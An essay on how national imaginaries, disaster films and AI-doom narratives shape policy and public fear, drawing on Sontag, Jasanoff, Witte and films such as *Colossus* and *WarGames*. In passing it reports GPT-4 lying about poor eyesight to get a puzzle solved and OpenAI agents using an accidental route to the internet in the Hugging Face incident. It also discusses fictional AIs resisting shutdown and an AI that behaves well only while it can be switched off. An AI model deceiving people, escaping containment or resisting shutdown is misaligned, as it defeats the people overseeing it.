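South Korea's imaginary began to form before the state existed. In January 1947, the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* was running columns titled "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". Ten years later, President Syngman Rhee asked a physicist whether the country could build atomic bombs. The imaginary became embedded in institutions under Park Chung Hee, who took power in 1961 and treated science as a means to economic growth. Jasanoff and Kim call it "atoms for development". Park's authoritarian constitution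 of 1972 included an article on promoting science and technology to serve the economy, so objecting to a reactor could seem like objecting to national development.

Resistance followed, and the South Korean government had to respond. In 1992 a ministry set up a foundation to calm fears about nuclear facilities, and the government later promised $300 million, plus $8.5 million a year, to whichever region would take the nuclear waste. Even so, the vision kept spreading. When South Korea planned to supply reactors to North Korea, many activists who opposed nuclear power at home, or sympathised with its opponents, welcomed the plan because they hoped it would ease tension between the two countries.

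In the United States, the government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control, and its main idea was containment. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a residents' group argued that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would harm people's mental health. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the regulator did not have to consider this. The ruling, which Jasanoff and Kim cite, fits their account well because it left the regulator responsible for containing the reactor but not for people's dread of it.

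Jasanoff and Kim argue that these imaginaries led the two countries to respond very differently to the same accidents. The comparison is useful because it tries to explain why the responses differed. But generals ruled South Korea for much of this period, and the country had hardly any oil. Either fact could explain both its enthusiasm for reactors and its policy on them.

Not every vision passes through all four phases. Hendriks and colleagues describe research in Sweden on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which won over technical experts and some policymakers but not wider society. By contrast, almost everyone knows about the killer robots in films, but for decades hardly any institution planned around them.

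### When a film's image counts

Premediation can happen without anybody making a plan. Citrini's memo already counts as premediation, but it would become part of an imaginary only if institutions reorganised themselves around the future it described. An ideology, such as a belief in free markets, covers far more than one technology and needn't include a definite picture of the future. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, another page by the Harvard programme, adds that imaginaries are less explicit than policy agendas and that, unlike the ready-made packages of images and arguments in media coverage, they often involve the active use of state power.

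A popular plot may have no institutional support. The image of Skynet becomes part of an imaginary when people in an institution rely on it to justify or organise what they do. This would happen if a defence ministry required a human to approve every missile launch and explained the rule to new officers by showing them *The Terminator*, but not if a minister only joked about the film.

Jasanoff and Kim say in a footnote that popular culture plays a critical role in imaginaries, but they leave it out of their article. Another footnote shows how hard that role is to study. The sociologists Gamson and Modigliani had found that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared in media coverage of nuclear power in a decade that included Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim call this misleading, citing about 40,800 results from a Google image search and the historian Spencer Weart's argument that people can connect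 reactors with bombs subconsciously. The search results show that the image is popular, but not that any regulator was thinking of it. And if the connection is subconscious, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

### Three manifestos about AI

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the theory to AI risk by comparing three camps through one text each. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, represents those who fear human extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022 represents critical scholars concerned with present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation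 of workers.

They examine each text on four dimensions.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superhuman AI destroys humanity unless governments intervene | Abundance, as technology solves every material problem | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and in the end everyone loses | Builders and markets lead, while regulators get in the way | Communities share in the research and earn pay for it |
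| Role of science and technology | Progress passes out of human hands | The source of growth and moral progress | Never neutral, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| Human agency | A global "off switch", with little time to create it | Entrepreneurs, if governments leave them alone | Organised pressure from below |

*The Terminator* appears in this comparison on the side that fears AI least. Andreessen associates his critics with old dystopian stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, and treats the film as an example of the pessimism he thinks holds progress back. The same image can therefore serve an imaginary that the film's makers would hardly recognise.

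Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They think this narrows the range of policies governments consider. For example, modest measures can seem pointless when the choice is presented as extinction or a global halt.

The charge of determinism is partly unfair. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is making a conditional forecast that the patient has every reason to act on. Whether MIRI's forecast is right depends on the evidence for it, not on how drastic it sounds. Manifestos are also written to argue for one remedy, so three of them were likely to look single-minded. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that their study is a snapshot and doesn't cover every position.

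They then look for similar assumptions in government policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, which could miss the misuse of a supposedly low-risk system. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computation behind a model, as though more computation meant more danger. The Trump administration's order of January 2025 described AI as a race that America must win. Brazil treats AI as a condition of economic development, Russia as a way to avoid depending on Western platforms, and China as a tool for modernisation and social stability. They are less critical of Britain's AI Security Institute because it considers catastrophic risks together with harms that people can already observe.

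These examples show that policies resemble manifestos, but not that the manifestos limited what governments did. If determinism underlies both Biden's order and the policy that replaced it, then determinism doesn't decide whether a government regulates. And no government has adopted the off switch that MIRI wants. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.

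Two earlier studies that they summarise suggest how visions enter institutions. Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that different groups brought conflicting imaginaries to the consultation, so public consultations are at least one way that visions reach officials. Bareis and Katzenbach studied AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and described a "lock-in" effect. Once a government has spent money because of a promise, it needs the promise to come true and has a reason to keep repeating it.

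### The extinction warning in the European Parliament

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use her speech as a leading example of their claim that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions".

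They base that claim about policy on examples in their introduction, and their own research doesn't test it. The research is a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers, selected from 233 search results, and at least two people read each one. They found that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans or by attributing consciousness to it, and that few address infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is useful evidence about academic writing up to September 2024, when the search ended.

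Those examples vary in strength. The strongest is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of AI models and made companies legally liable. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it, so the link between the narrative and the bill's text is unusually direct, though the governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues also mention that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about catastrophic risk, became a chair of one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the Commission could have wanted him solely because he is among the most distinguished researchers in the field. They also say that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, which is odd because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen to represent that agenda's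 opponents.

Von der Leyen's speech certainly performed the warning in public, but it is harder to say what the speech changed. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement appeared. In the same speech, she called for an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train their models. The offer doesn't suggest that she expects AI to end the world, although a person can consistently fear one kind of AI and subsidise another. The warning may have mattered more to the Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which negotiators agreed that December, but establishing this would require comparing the successive drafts.

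### Telling a cause from a quotation

Suppose an official quotes a story about an AI takeover, and her department then tightens its rules. The story may have frightened her into tightening them. She may have wanted a striking line for a policy her staff had decided on months earlier. She and the writer may both have been responding to the same test results. Or the rules may suit companies that can afford to comply with them, as critics of doom stories often suspect.

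Dated drafts would help to identify a line borrowed only for decoration, because the rules would be the same before and after she came across the story. It would also help to know whether she gave anything up, since quoting a warning requires no sacrifice, unlike delaying a project that her own government wants.

Researchers could look for errors that show whether a policy came from a story or from evidence. Mapmakers used to add a fictitious street to their maps so they could identify copies, and stories contain similar giveaways. A rule that assumed a dangerous AI would be one machine in one building would probably be based more on HAL than on any engineer's report. Researchers could also check whether a policy changes when the evidence does. If later tests are reassuring, a policy based on tests should loosen, but one based on a story might not.

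Cases where interests and the story conflict are the best test of which one explains an official's support for a rule. If she keeps supporting the rule after it starts to hurt the companies she used to favour, the companies' interests don't explain her support. Researchers could also compare departments that had the same evidence and lobbyists, but where only some of the officials had encountered the story.

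In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it that June and a few days later asked General John Vessey, his most senior military officer, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computer systems. The timing and Reagan's recorded question make it likely that the film contributed to the directive, but he acted after an inquiry had confirmed part of the plot. The directive dealt with protecting systems from intruders and did not address the film's more frightening idea, a computer that can't tell a war from a game.

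Scholars of imaginaries might object to this way of testing. *Methodological Pointers*, also from the Harvard programme, recommends interpretive methods, which suit questions about what people meant by their actions. Jasanoff's wider theory also holds that visions and institutions produce each other, so asking which came first may be the wrong question. That is reasonable for a fifty-year national programme. But the claim that fiction prepares a society for disaster is causal, because it implies that the society would have been less prepared without the fiction.

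### Whether risk imaginaries distort policy

Bareis and colleagues think that the catastrophe narrative pulls attention away from existing problems, such as the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups and society's dependence on infrastructure that a few companies own. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who warned against starting an argument with "if this technology ever worked" and soon treating it as though it did. They also borrow "wishful worries", the scholar Brock's term for problems it would be nice to have compared with the ones people really face.

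Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to focus on what AI systems actually do. Officials would keep a public record of harms, test policies on a small scale and revise them as results came in. Oldenburg and Papyshev also observe that procedures for complaints and compensation are underdeveloped, and that victims of AI incidents rarely receive anything.

The argument for imagining catastrophes in advance is that society can't learn from some harms afterwards, and officials can't write rules against events that nobody has described. Oldenburg and Papyshev take this argument seriously but reply that scenarios should serve as hypotheses to test. They give the example of the American nuclear regulator, which calculates the probability of rare accidents and also revised its rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that the comparison may fail, because people who had lost control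 of a powerful AI might get no second chance. They answer only that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, so society can improve its safeguards before the stakes rise.

That answer works only if small failures resemble the large one. Weak bolts on an aircraft usually show some wear before they break, so inspectors can find them. An AI system that behaved well while people could switch it off, and badly only once they couldn't, would show no such signs beforehand. Neither paper settles whether real systems could behave like that.

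Officials who ignore stories of catastrophe would still be exposed to hopeful imaginaries. Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that OpenAI and Anthropic both construct imaginaries of artificial general intelligence, and that two essays from late 2024 do so with much the same rhetorical strategy. South Korea's vision of "atoms for development" shows that a hopeful imaginary can also shape what a government does about safety.

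An official who can't tell which vision is right can still ask whether a rule would be useful if the story behind it were false. Requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems quickly would help against ordinary faults and criminal misuse, even if no AI ever tried to take over. A worldwide halt to AI development would be enormously expensive and would make sense only if the story were roughly true, so a government should want much better evidence before agreeing to one.

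## The objection that disaster stories offer spectacle, not preparation

Cinema audiences, unlike officials, aren't choosing rules, and many critics think they come for the spectacle, to enjoy watching a disaster rather than to understand it or act on it. On this view, disaster films do little to prepare people for an emergency. Susan Sontag made the classic case in "The Imagination of Disaster", an essay published in the American magazine *Commentary* in October 1965.

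### Sontag on the films of the 1950s

Sontag starts with the plot, because she thinks science-fiction films are as predictable as Westerns. In the big colour productions, a young scientist sees the monster or spaceship arrive, and nobody believes him until it destroys something in front of a crowd and kills the local police. Scientists and generals confer in the capital, the hero lectures at a blackboard, and nations set aside their quarrels. The first counterattack fails and cities burn. Then the hero finds the enemy's weakness, an untested weapon works, and he and his girlfriend look at the sky and wonder whether the threat will return. This plot is poor preparation because the danger comes from outside, the remedy is a bigger weapon, and the public has nothing to do but run.

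Sontag thinks people watch disaster films mainly for the destruction, which a film can show in far more detail than a novel. Woolfolk quotes her remark that disaster in them "is rarely viewed intensively; it is always extensive", meaning that the films show destruction on a large scale but seldom stay with one victim. Sontag says they hardly ever take the viewer inside a character's feelings, and names *The Incredible Shrinking Man* (1957) as an exception. If she is right, these films prompt little of the mental simulation that Oatley describes, because it requires the audience to take on a character's goals.

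Enjoying the destruction of a city ought to trouble people. Sontag explains that it doesn't because the monster is ugly, predatory and not human, which lets the audience enjoy cruelty and revenge with a clear conscience. She calls this an extreme moral simplification. She also finds no social criticism in the films, which take people's feeling that modern life is making them less human and blame it on an alien.

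In a passage that The Other Journal (2010) quotes, Sontag called the nuclear threat of "collective incineration and extinction which could come at any time" almost insupportable psychologically. She argued that fantasy helps people bear this threat by distracting them with exotic dangers and happy endings, but also gets them used to it by making it seem normal. She thought the films bred a strange apathy about radiation and destruction, which she found depressing. She called their imagery "the emblem of an inadequate response", but added that the films were only a sample of a much wider inadequacy. *The Imagination of Disaster 2.0*, a PopMatters essay about horror in the age of the pandemic, sums up her complaint as valid concerns with formulaic conclusions.

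Sontag inferred the apathy from the films and didn't study their audiences. The American survey of April 2020 doesn't settle the matter, because one would expect horror fans to be less distressed whether the films had made them apathetic or taught them to cope. There is some historical reason to doubt her. Mass campaigns against nuclear weapons took place in the same years as these films, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests, partly because of public alarm about fallout. But the campaigners may not have been the people who watched the films. Her conclusion also depends on which films one counts. *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, both released in 1964, each trace a nuclear disaster to particular procedures and the people who trusted them.

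### September 2001 as a film people had already seen

After the attacks of September 2001, two European philosophers took the argument further. In *The Spirit of Terrorism*, Baudrillard (2001) claimed that everybody had dreamed of the destruction of a power as dominant as the United States. In his view, disaster films reveal this wish and also exorcise it by burying it under special effects. People who watched the towers fall therefore already had the picture in their heads, he argued: "the image is there first, with the added thrill of the real".

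Slavoj Žižek wrote *Welcome to the Desert of the Real!*, whose title is a line from *The Matrix*, within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He compares them to the sinking of the *Titanic*, which was a shock even though people had already fantasised about such a disaster. Americans had enjoyed seeing their cities ruined in films from *Escape from New York* (1981) to *Independence Day*, so, he writes, "America got what it fantasized about, and this was the greatest surprise".

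Neither man gives evidence that people wished for the attacks, and plenty of people enjoy murder mysteries without wanting a murder. The essay *Critique, Fantasy, and September 11* objects to Žižek's claim that Americans lived in an "insulated artificial universe", since the people who died in the towers had cleaned toilets, changed nappies and been ill like anyone else. But the attacks still came as a shock after decades of disaster films, which is a problem for the view that the films are a rehearsal.

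Žižek also suggests how films might lead people to respond badly. He compares the popular picture of Osama bin Laden to Blofeld, the master criminal whose secret base James Bond blows up so that life can return to normal. People who think this way will look for an evil outsider to destroy. Žižek hoped Americans would instead move from "this should not happen here" to "this should not happen anywhere", but feared they would not. Still, almost any government would have pursued the attackers, whatever films its citizens had seen.

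The *Titanic* is a better example than Žižek realises. In 1898 the American writer Morgan Robertson published *Futility*, a novella about a huge liner called the *Titan* that hits an iceberg in the North Atlantic and sinks with too few lifeboats. Fourteen years later the *Titanic* sailed with lifeboat places for only about half the people on board. Robertson's story contained a detail that could have saved hundreds of lives, but governments changed the rules on lifeboats only after the real ship had sunk. This shows that a story can be right about the thing that matters and still have no effect, although hardly anyone had read the novella, and a famous story might have had more influence.

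### Jameson on imagining the end of the world

The Marxist critic Fredric Jameson rejected the idea that science fiction prepares people. *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?* (Jameson, 1982) describes the usual defence of the genre, which is that it acts as a kind of shock absorber. Its stories "train our organisms to expect the unexpected" (quoted in Shaplin). Jameson replied that people no longer believed in the marvellous futures the stories were supposed to train them for. He thought science fiction was useful instead for letting readers see their own present as the past of some later time. He found even its failures informative, because they revealed what people could not imagine.

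Jameson is better known for a remark about one such failure. In 1994 he wrote that people today find it easier to imagine the ruin of nature than "the breakdown of late capitalism", a version O'Toole (2019) found and posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In 2003 he restated it as something "someone once said", replacing the ruin of nature with the end of the world. Hatherley (2024), in *Fredric Jameson’s capitalist horror show*, notes that people often credit this later version to Žižek or the critic Mark Fisher. In the sentence after the 2003 remark, which Goranson (2019) quotes on the same mailing list, Jameson says we can now watch people trying "to imagine capitalism by way of imagining the end of the world".

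The remark fits AI films rather well. Audiences can easily picture machines that kill billions of people, but it is hard to think of a popular film in which a government tells a company not to build such a machine and the company obeys. If people can picture the catastrophe but none of the decisions that lead up to it, they will find it hard to argue about those decisions. Films may leave those decisions out, though, simply because explosions are easier to film than legislation. People can also imagine stopping when they want to. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies to pause work on more powerful systems. The companies didn't pause, which seems to reflect a lack of power or agreement more than a lack of imagination.

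### Everyday feeling and critical dystopias

Grusin aimed his complaint about talk of spectacle partly at Baudrillard and Žižek, who, in words that Barreneche quotes, leave out "the materiality or agency of mediation". In other words, screens and news services affect people's feelings all day through alerts, headlines and half-heard bulletins, and a critic who focuses on one astonishing image will miss this. A woman may see *The Terminator* twice in her life, but every week she may come across a joke about Skynet or a picture of a red-eyed robot above an article about hospital software.

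This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a disaster film is a show that people forget on the way home, but it doesn't show that seeing robots every week does a viewer any good. Sontag worried that repeated images produce apathy, which is also an everyday feeling. She expects repeated exposure to leave people numb, while Grusin expects it to leave them slightly afraid. Researchers could compare these predictions by showing volunteers robot images for several weeks and then measuring how much a report of a real AI fault disturbs them.

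Other critics reply that many stories don't fit Sontag's description. Literary scholars such as Tom Moylan and Raffaella Baccolini use "critical dystopia" for a story that examines how a bad society came about and leaves some hope of changing it. McKibbin (2012), in *Science Fiction*, remarks that it was as if Sontag's essay had set off a rush to make the genre political. Freedman, in *Kubrick's 2001 and the Possibility of a Science-Fiction Cinema*, argues that Kubrick typically takes a genre's conventions apart and puts them back together in better order. *2001* has no burning cities, and when HAL kills three sleeping astronauts, the film shows their deaths only as lines going flat on a monitor.

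Woolfolk thinks Sontag was wrong even about the films she had in mind. He says science is always implicated in their disasters, so the films challenge the modern faith that technical progress brings moral progress. That is true, but a film can present science in general as the cause of a disaster without explaining how it happened. Viewers may then learn that laboratories are dangerous, but not what precaution would have prevented the disaster.

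### *Terminator 2* and *Colossus*

*Terminator 2* was the biggest hit of 1991, and it looks like a clear example of what Sontag disliked. A killer arrives from the future. Sarah Connor knows what is coming, but she is in a psychiatric hospital because the doctors think she is mad. The audience sees a man made of liquid metal, a truck chase and a helicopter flying under a bridge.

But the film also deals with causes. Miles Dyson, a likeable engineer at Cyberdyne Systems, is copying a damaged chip to develop the one that will lead to Skynet. He once asked where the damaged chip came from, and his superiors told him not to ask. When he learns what his work will do, he helps to destroy it. A real engineer could learn from Dyson, for example, that an employer's refusal to answer a question is itself a warning sign.

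Probably few viewers did. The film explains Skynet's takeover in a conversation in a car that lasts about a minute. The military put the system in charge of its bombers, the system learned very fast, the operators panicked and tried to switch it off, and it launched nuclear missiles. Little else in the film, which runs for more than two hours, bears on AI safety. Detrow, the NPR host, remembered the playground scene instead. The 2003 sequel dropped the hopeful ending and made the disaster inevitable, because a series about killer robots couldn't continue if the heroes had prevented the disaster.

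*Colossus: The Forbin Project* fits Sontag's argument much less well. There is little destruction to enjoy, and for much of the film worried men in a control room read messages from a computer. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain and deliberately left no way to get in or turn it off, because an enemy might use one. This was meant to keep the country safe, but it also means nobody can stop the machine. Nobody in the story is wicked. Forbin is clever and proud, and the president wants a deterrent that the Soviet Union will believe in. Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, nevertheless lists *Colossus* beside *Independence Day* as an example of violent spectacle, in a group of films where "reason sleeps". That seems unfair, because the disaster in *Colossus* follows so logically from a design decision.

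Somebody who has seen *Colossus* could usefully ask any official what they have made impossible to switch off, and why. The film offers little help beyond that. The engineers try to disarm the computer and fail, and at the end the computer promises that people will come to love it. The film examines causes, as a critical dystopia should, but it lacks the hope that such a work would also offer.

Sontag's account is too sweeping for the genre, but it may still describe what most audiences take away. Far fewer people have seen *Colossus* than *Terminator 2*, and when journalists want an example of a killer computer, they cite Skynet. The claim that fiction prepares a society depends on the films most people have seen and the parts they remember. A thoughtful film that hardly anyone mentions can't do much to prepare a whole country, although it might help prepare the few hundred people who design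 such systems, if they watched it.

### The charge that AI doom is a displacement

Sontag thought the bomb was dangerous and that films made people too calm about it. Recent critics of AI doom stories make almost the opposite complaint, that the stories frighten people about an imaginary or at best remote danger and so distract them from real damage. Sontag's argument implies that people should worry more about the danger on the screen, and the newer one implies that they should worry less, so anyone who uses both against AI films has to say which films and audiences each applies to.

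Heffernan bases her version of the objection on the psychoanalytic idea of displacement, in which someone redirects a feeling they can't admit toward a safer object, as when a man who is afraid to get angry with his boss shouts at his dog. She thinks the AI industry's fear of autonomous machines replaces an environmental and social responsibility that the industry can't admit. She contrasts two of Kubrick's projects. For *2001*, he consulted computer scientists and at first embraced their vision of evolving, immortal machines, and the film then influenced their research. By the 1980s, when he was working on *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which Steven Spielberg completed after his death, faith in progress had faded. Kubrick made AI the subject of a dark fairy tale about a company that keeps trying to turn machines into living beings despite a climate crisis.

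The contrast works well as film criticism, because *A.I.* keeps the company in view while *2001* lets the audience forget who built HAL. Displacement is much harder to check as an explanation of why people are afraid. If guilt about environmental damage caused the fear, people outside the industry should be less afraid than people in it, and engineers who openly admit the damage should worry less about extinction than those who deny it. A survey could test both predictions. The dates also fit poorly with Heffernan's explanation, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of human extinction in *Superintelligence* in 2014, well before the boom in giant AI data centres.

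*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) makes a related argument, that such stories reveal more about people than about language models. It argues from a single anecdote, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari told to television audiences. According to Harari, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it asked a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it had poor eyesight. One audience gasped at the story, but the article calls Harari's account "wildly misleading."

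The correction is fair. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web itself in that test, and a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran it, had suggested the site and carried out the steps. But GPT-4 did come up with the lie about poor eyesight. Harari left out the humans, which made a modest result sound more dramatic than it was, but omitting the lie would be just as misleading. Someone preparing for AI fraud needs to know about both the human help and the lie, because together they show that a person could already use such a system to help deceive someone else.

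### The charge that extinction sells the product

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

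The science writer Philip Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but complains that journalists didn't ask them how they knew. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the recent break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which anyone could have read about, and nobody asked Hubinger where his number came from. Ball thinks such warnings can serve as a smokescreen for fraud, deepfakes and other harms that need urgent legislation. Experiments can test this claim about public attention.

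In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published that October, Ball goes further and says the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. But the earlier warnings he lists came from Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom was selling an AI model. It would be more accurate to say the industry adopted the story and gave it a much larger audience.

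*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) links the commercial value of such warnings to AI companies' need for enormous investment. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio replies that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, "intentional or not". He grants that the risks can be real.

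Without the claim about intent, this argument is about effects, and it needs evidence that the warnings attract buyers or investors. Some of what Serazio reports suggests they don't. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The commercials offered help with book clubs and children's letters, so the companies don't seem to think that advertising doom would sell their products. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, after more than three years of prominent warnings. The warnings could still attract investors, who may be more interested than the public in how powerful the technology is. To find out, researchers could compare how much money companies raise, and on what terms, after a prominent warning and after a successful product launch.

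### What a motive can and cannot show

Even if Heffernan and Serazio were right about why people tell these stories, the danger could still be real. A company that sells burglar alarms benefits from talk of burglary, but that isn't evidence of how common burglary is. The films Sontag criticised served every psychological purpose she described, at a time when nuclear missiles were a real danger.

A motive does affect how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI seriously threatens human survival. She believes insiders would be 90 per cent likely to sound the alarm if the threat were real and 10 per cent likely if it weren't. When they do sound it, her estimate should rise to 50 per cent. Then she reads Serazio and decides that, since alarm is good for business, insiders would be 60 per cent likely to raise it even without a threat.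 Now her estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent, which is still higher than where she started. Her suspicion gives her a reason to ignore the insiders, but it shouldn't make her feel safer than she did before they spoke.

The sales motive also fits some insiders better than others. A chief executive about to sell shares has an obvious interest in seeming to command a fearsome technology, but Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Resigning doesn't make either of them right. Ball is also justified in asking for Hubinger's reasoning, because a probability given without a method is only an opinion. But Ball says the real counter-argument to the industry's claims is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". Framing may be what matters in deciding who gets to speak on the news, but changing it can't settle whether people could lose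 control of an AI system.

Many reports of the Hugging Face incident said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She says they could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention. Her account is more useful than the "gone rogue" story to anyone preparing for the next incident, because engineers can close a route and a manager can assign somebody to watch the model. But it is less reassuring than Ball seems to think, because the model did find and use the route, and being able to switch it off doesn't help much if nobody notices the problem.

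## Whether stories of catastrophe move people to act or to give up

A film can get the causes of a disaster right and still leave its audience feeling that nobody can do anything about it. Shannon Vallor, the philosopher who wrote *The AI Mirror* (2024), says in Nautilus that doomsaying about AI produces paralysis, apathy and resignation, while calls to action restore people's sense that they can change things. Sontag suspected that the films of the 1950s had a similar effect. Campaigners who use frightening stories assume instead that fear moves people to act. Psychologists have studied the question since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings, and one of the best-known theories holds that fear can have either effect, depending on whether people believe in a remedy.

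### Fear and the belief in a remedy

A fear appeal describes a severe and likely threat to get people to do something about it. To explain why these appeals so often fail, Kim Witte, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In this model, people make two judgements.

People first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they think no further about it. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged some 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but people tended to assume their own homes were fine, and few responded.

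In Witte's model, people who think a threat is serious then judge efficacy, or whether a remedy works and whether they could carry it out. Those who believe both try to control the danger. For example, a man who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen puts some on. Those who doubt either try to control their fear instead, by refusing to think about the threat, denying it or deciding that someone is manipulating them. The threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

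This implies that a warning can be too frightening. Suppose a woman's faith in a remedy is 6 out of 10. As her sense of the threat rises from 2 to 5, she becomes more ready to act. At 7, it exceeds her faith in the remedy, so she stops trying to prevent the danger and starts managing her fear. Witte calls the crossover the critical point, and someone with no faith in any remedy reaches it immediately. If she is right, a director who makes an AI more terrifying without making it seem easier to stop could lead worried viewers to give up.

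*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, contradicts her on this. It combined 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. They worked better when the message described a remedy, as Witte would expect. But messages without one still tended to help a little, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

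Witte's partial answer is that people who hear nothing about a remedy fall back on what they already believe, and most people have already heard of condoms and vaccines. Most people know of no way to stop a superhuman machine, so leaving out the remedy might do more harm in a story about AI. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a paper about vaccination, notes that fear appeals seem to work better when they recommend a one-time action than something people have to keep up, and controlling AI would presumably take many years of laws and inspections. Frightening messages can also sometimes backfire. The same paper cites an experiment in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

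Researchers still disagree about whether frightening people moves them to act. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a review by Kok and colleagues, who concluded that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and lists seven published comments on it. There is also little evidence about how fear appeals affect behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that had measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

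Witte's treatment of nuclear power shows another difficulty in applying the model to AI. She suggests that people living next to a reactor may control their fear by denying the risk, ignoring it or protesting angrily. Including protest seems wrong. Neighbours have no equivalent of sunscreen against a meltdown, so pressing the government to close or improve the reactor may be the only way they can reduce the danger. Most people are in the same position with AI, so a study that counted protest as a failure to cope would get its main result backwards.

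Witte's broader advice about reactors is better. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments assured people that their own reactors were safe. But people near two French nuclear stations were already worried and wanted to know about remedies. In a poll, 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them in an accident, another 43 per cent wanted to know about prevention and the effects of radioactivity, and only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident.

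### The remedies in three AI films

Most AI films aren't fear appeals in Witte's sense, because they don't recommend anything. Viewers can still form an idea of what would work and whether someone like them could do it.

At the end of *The Matrix*, the hero, Neo, tells the machines by telephone that he will show people a world without them, and then flies away. He can do this because he is the One, a prophesied saviour who can bend the rules of the simulated world, so the film offers a remedy that nobody else could use.

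In *Terminator 2*, the heroes blow up the laboratory developing Skynet's precursor and drop the remaining chips into molten steel. This seems to work, and unfortunately ordinary people could conceivably copy the bombing. Dyson also gives up his research, which is a lawful remedy, but few viewers have a dangerous project to abandon.

*WarGames* does better. The military hands control of its missiles to a computer because too many officers failed to turn their launch keys in a drill. Later, the screens at headquarters show a huge Soviet attack. A scientist persuades the general that it may be a simulation, so he waits and calls the bases that should have been destroyed, and someone answers. The remedy is to keep a person in charge who checks the machine's reports. Viewers can't do this themselves, but they can understand it and support politicians who would require it. The film also offers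 a less practical remedy, in which a teenager teaches the computer that nuclear war is futile by making it play noughts and crosses against itself.

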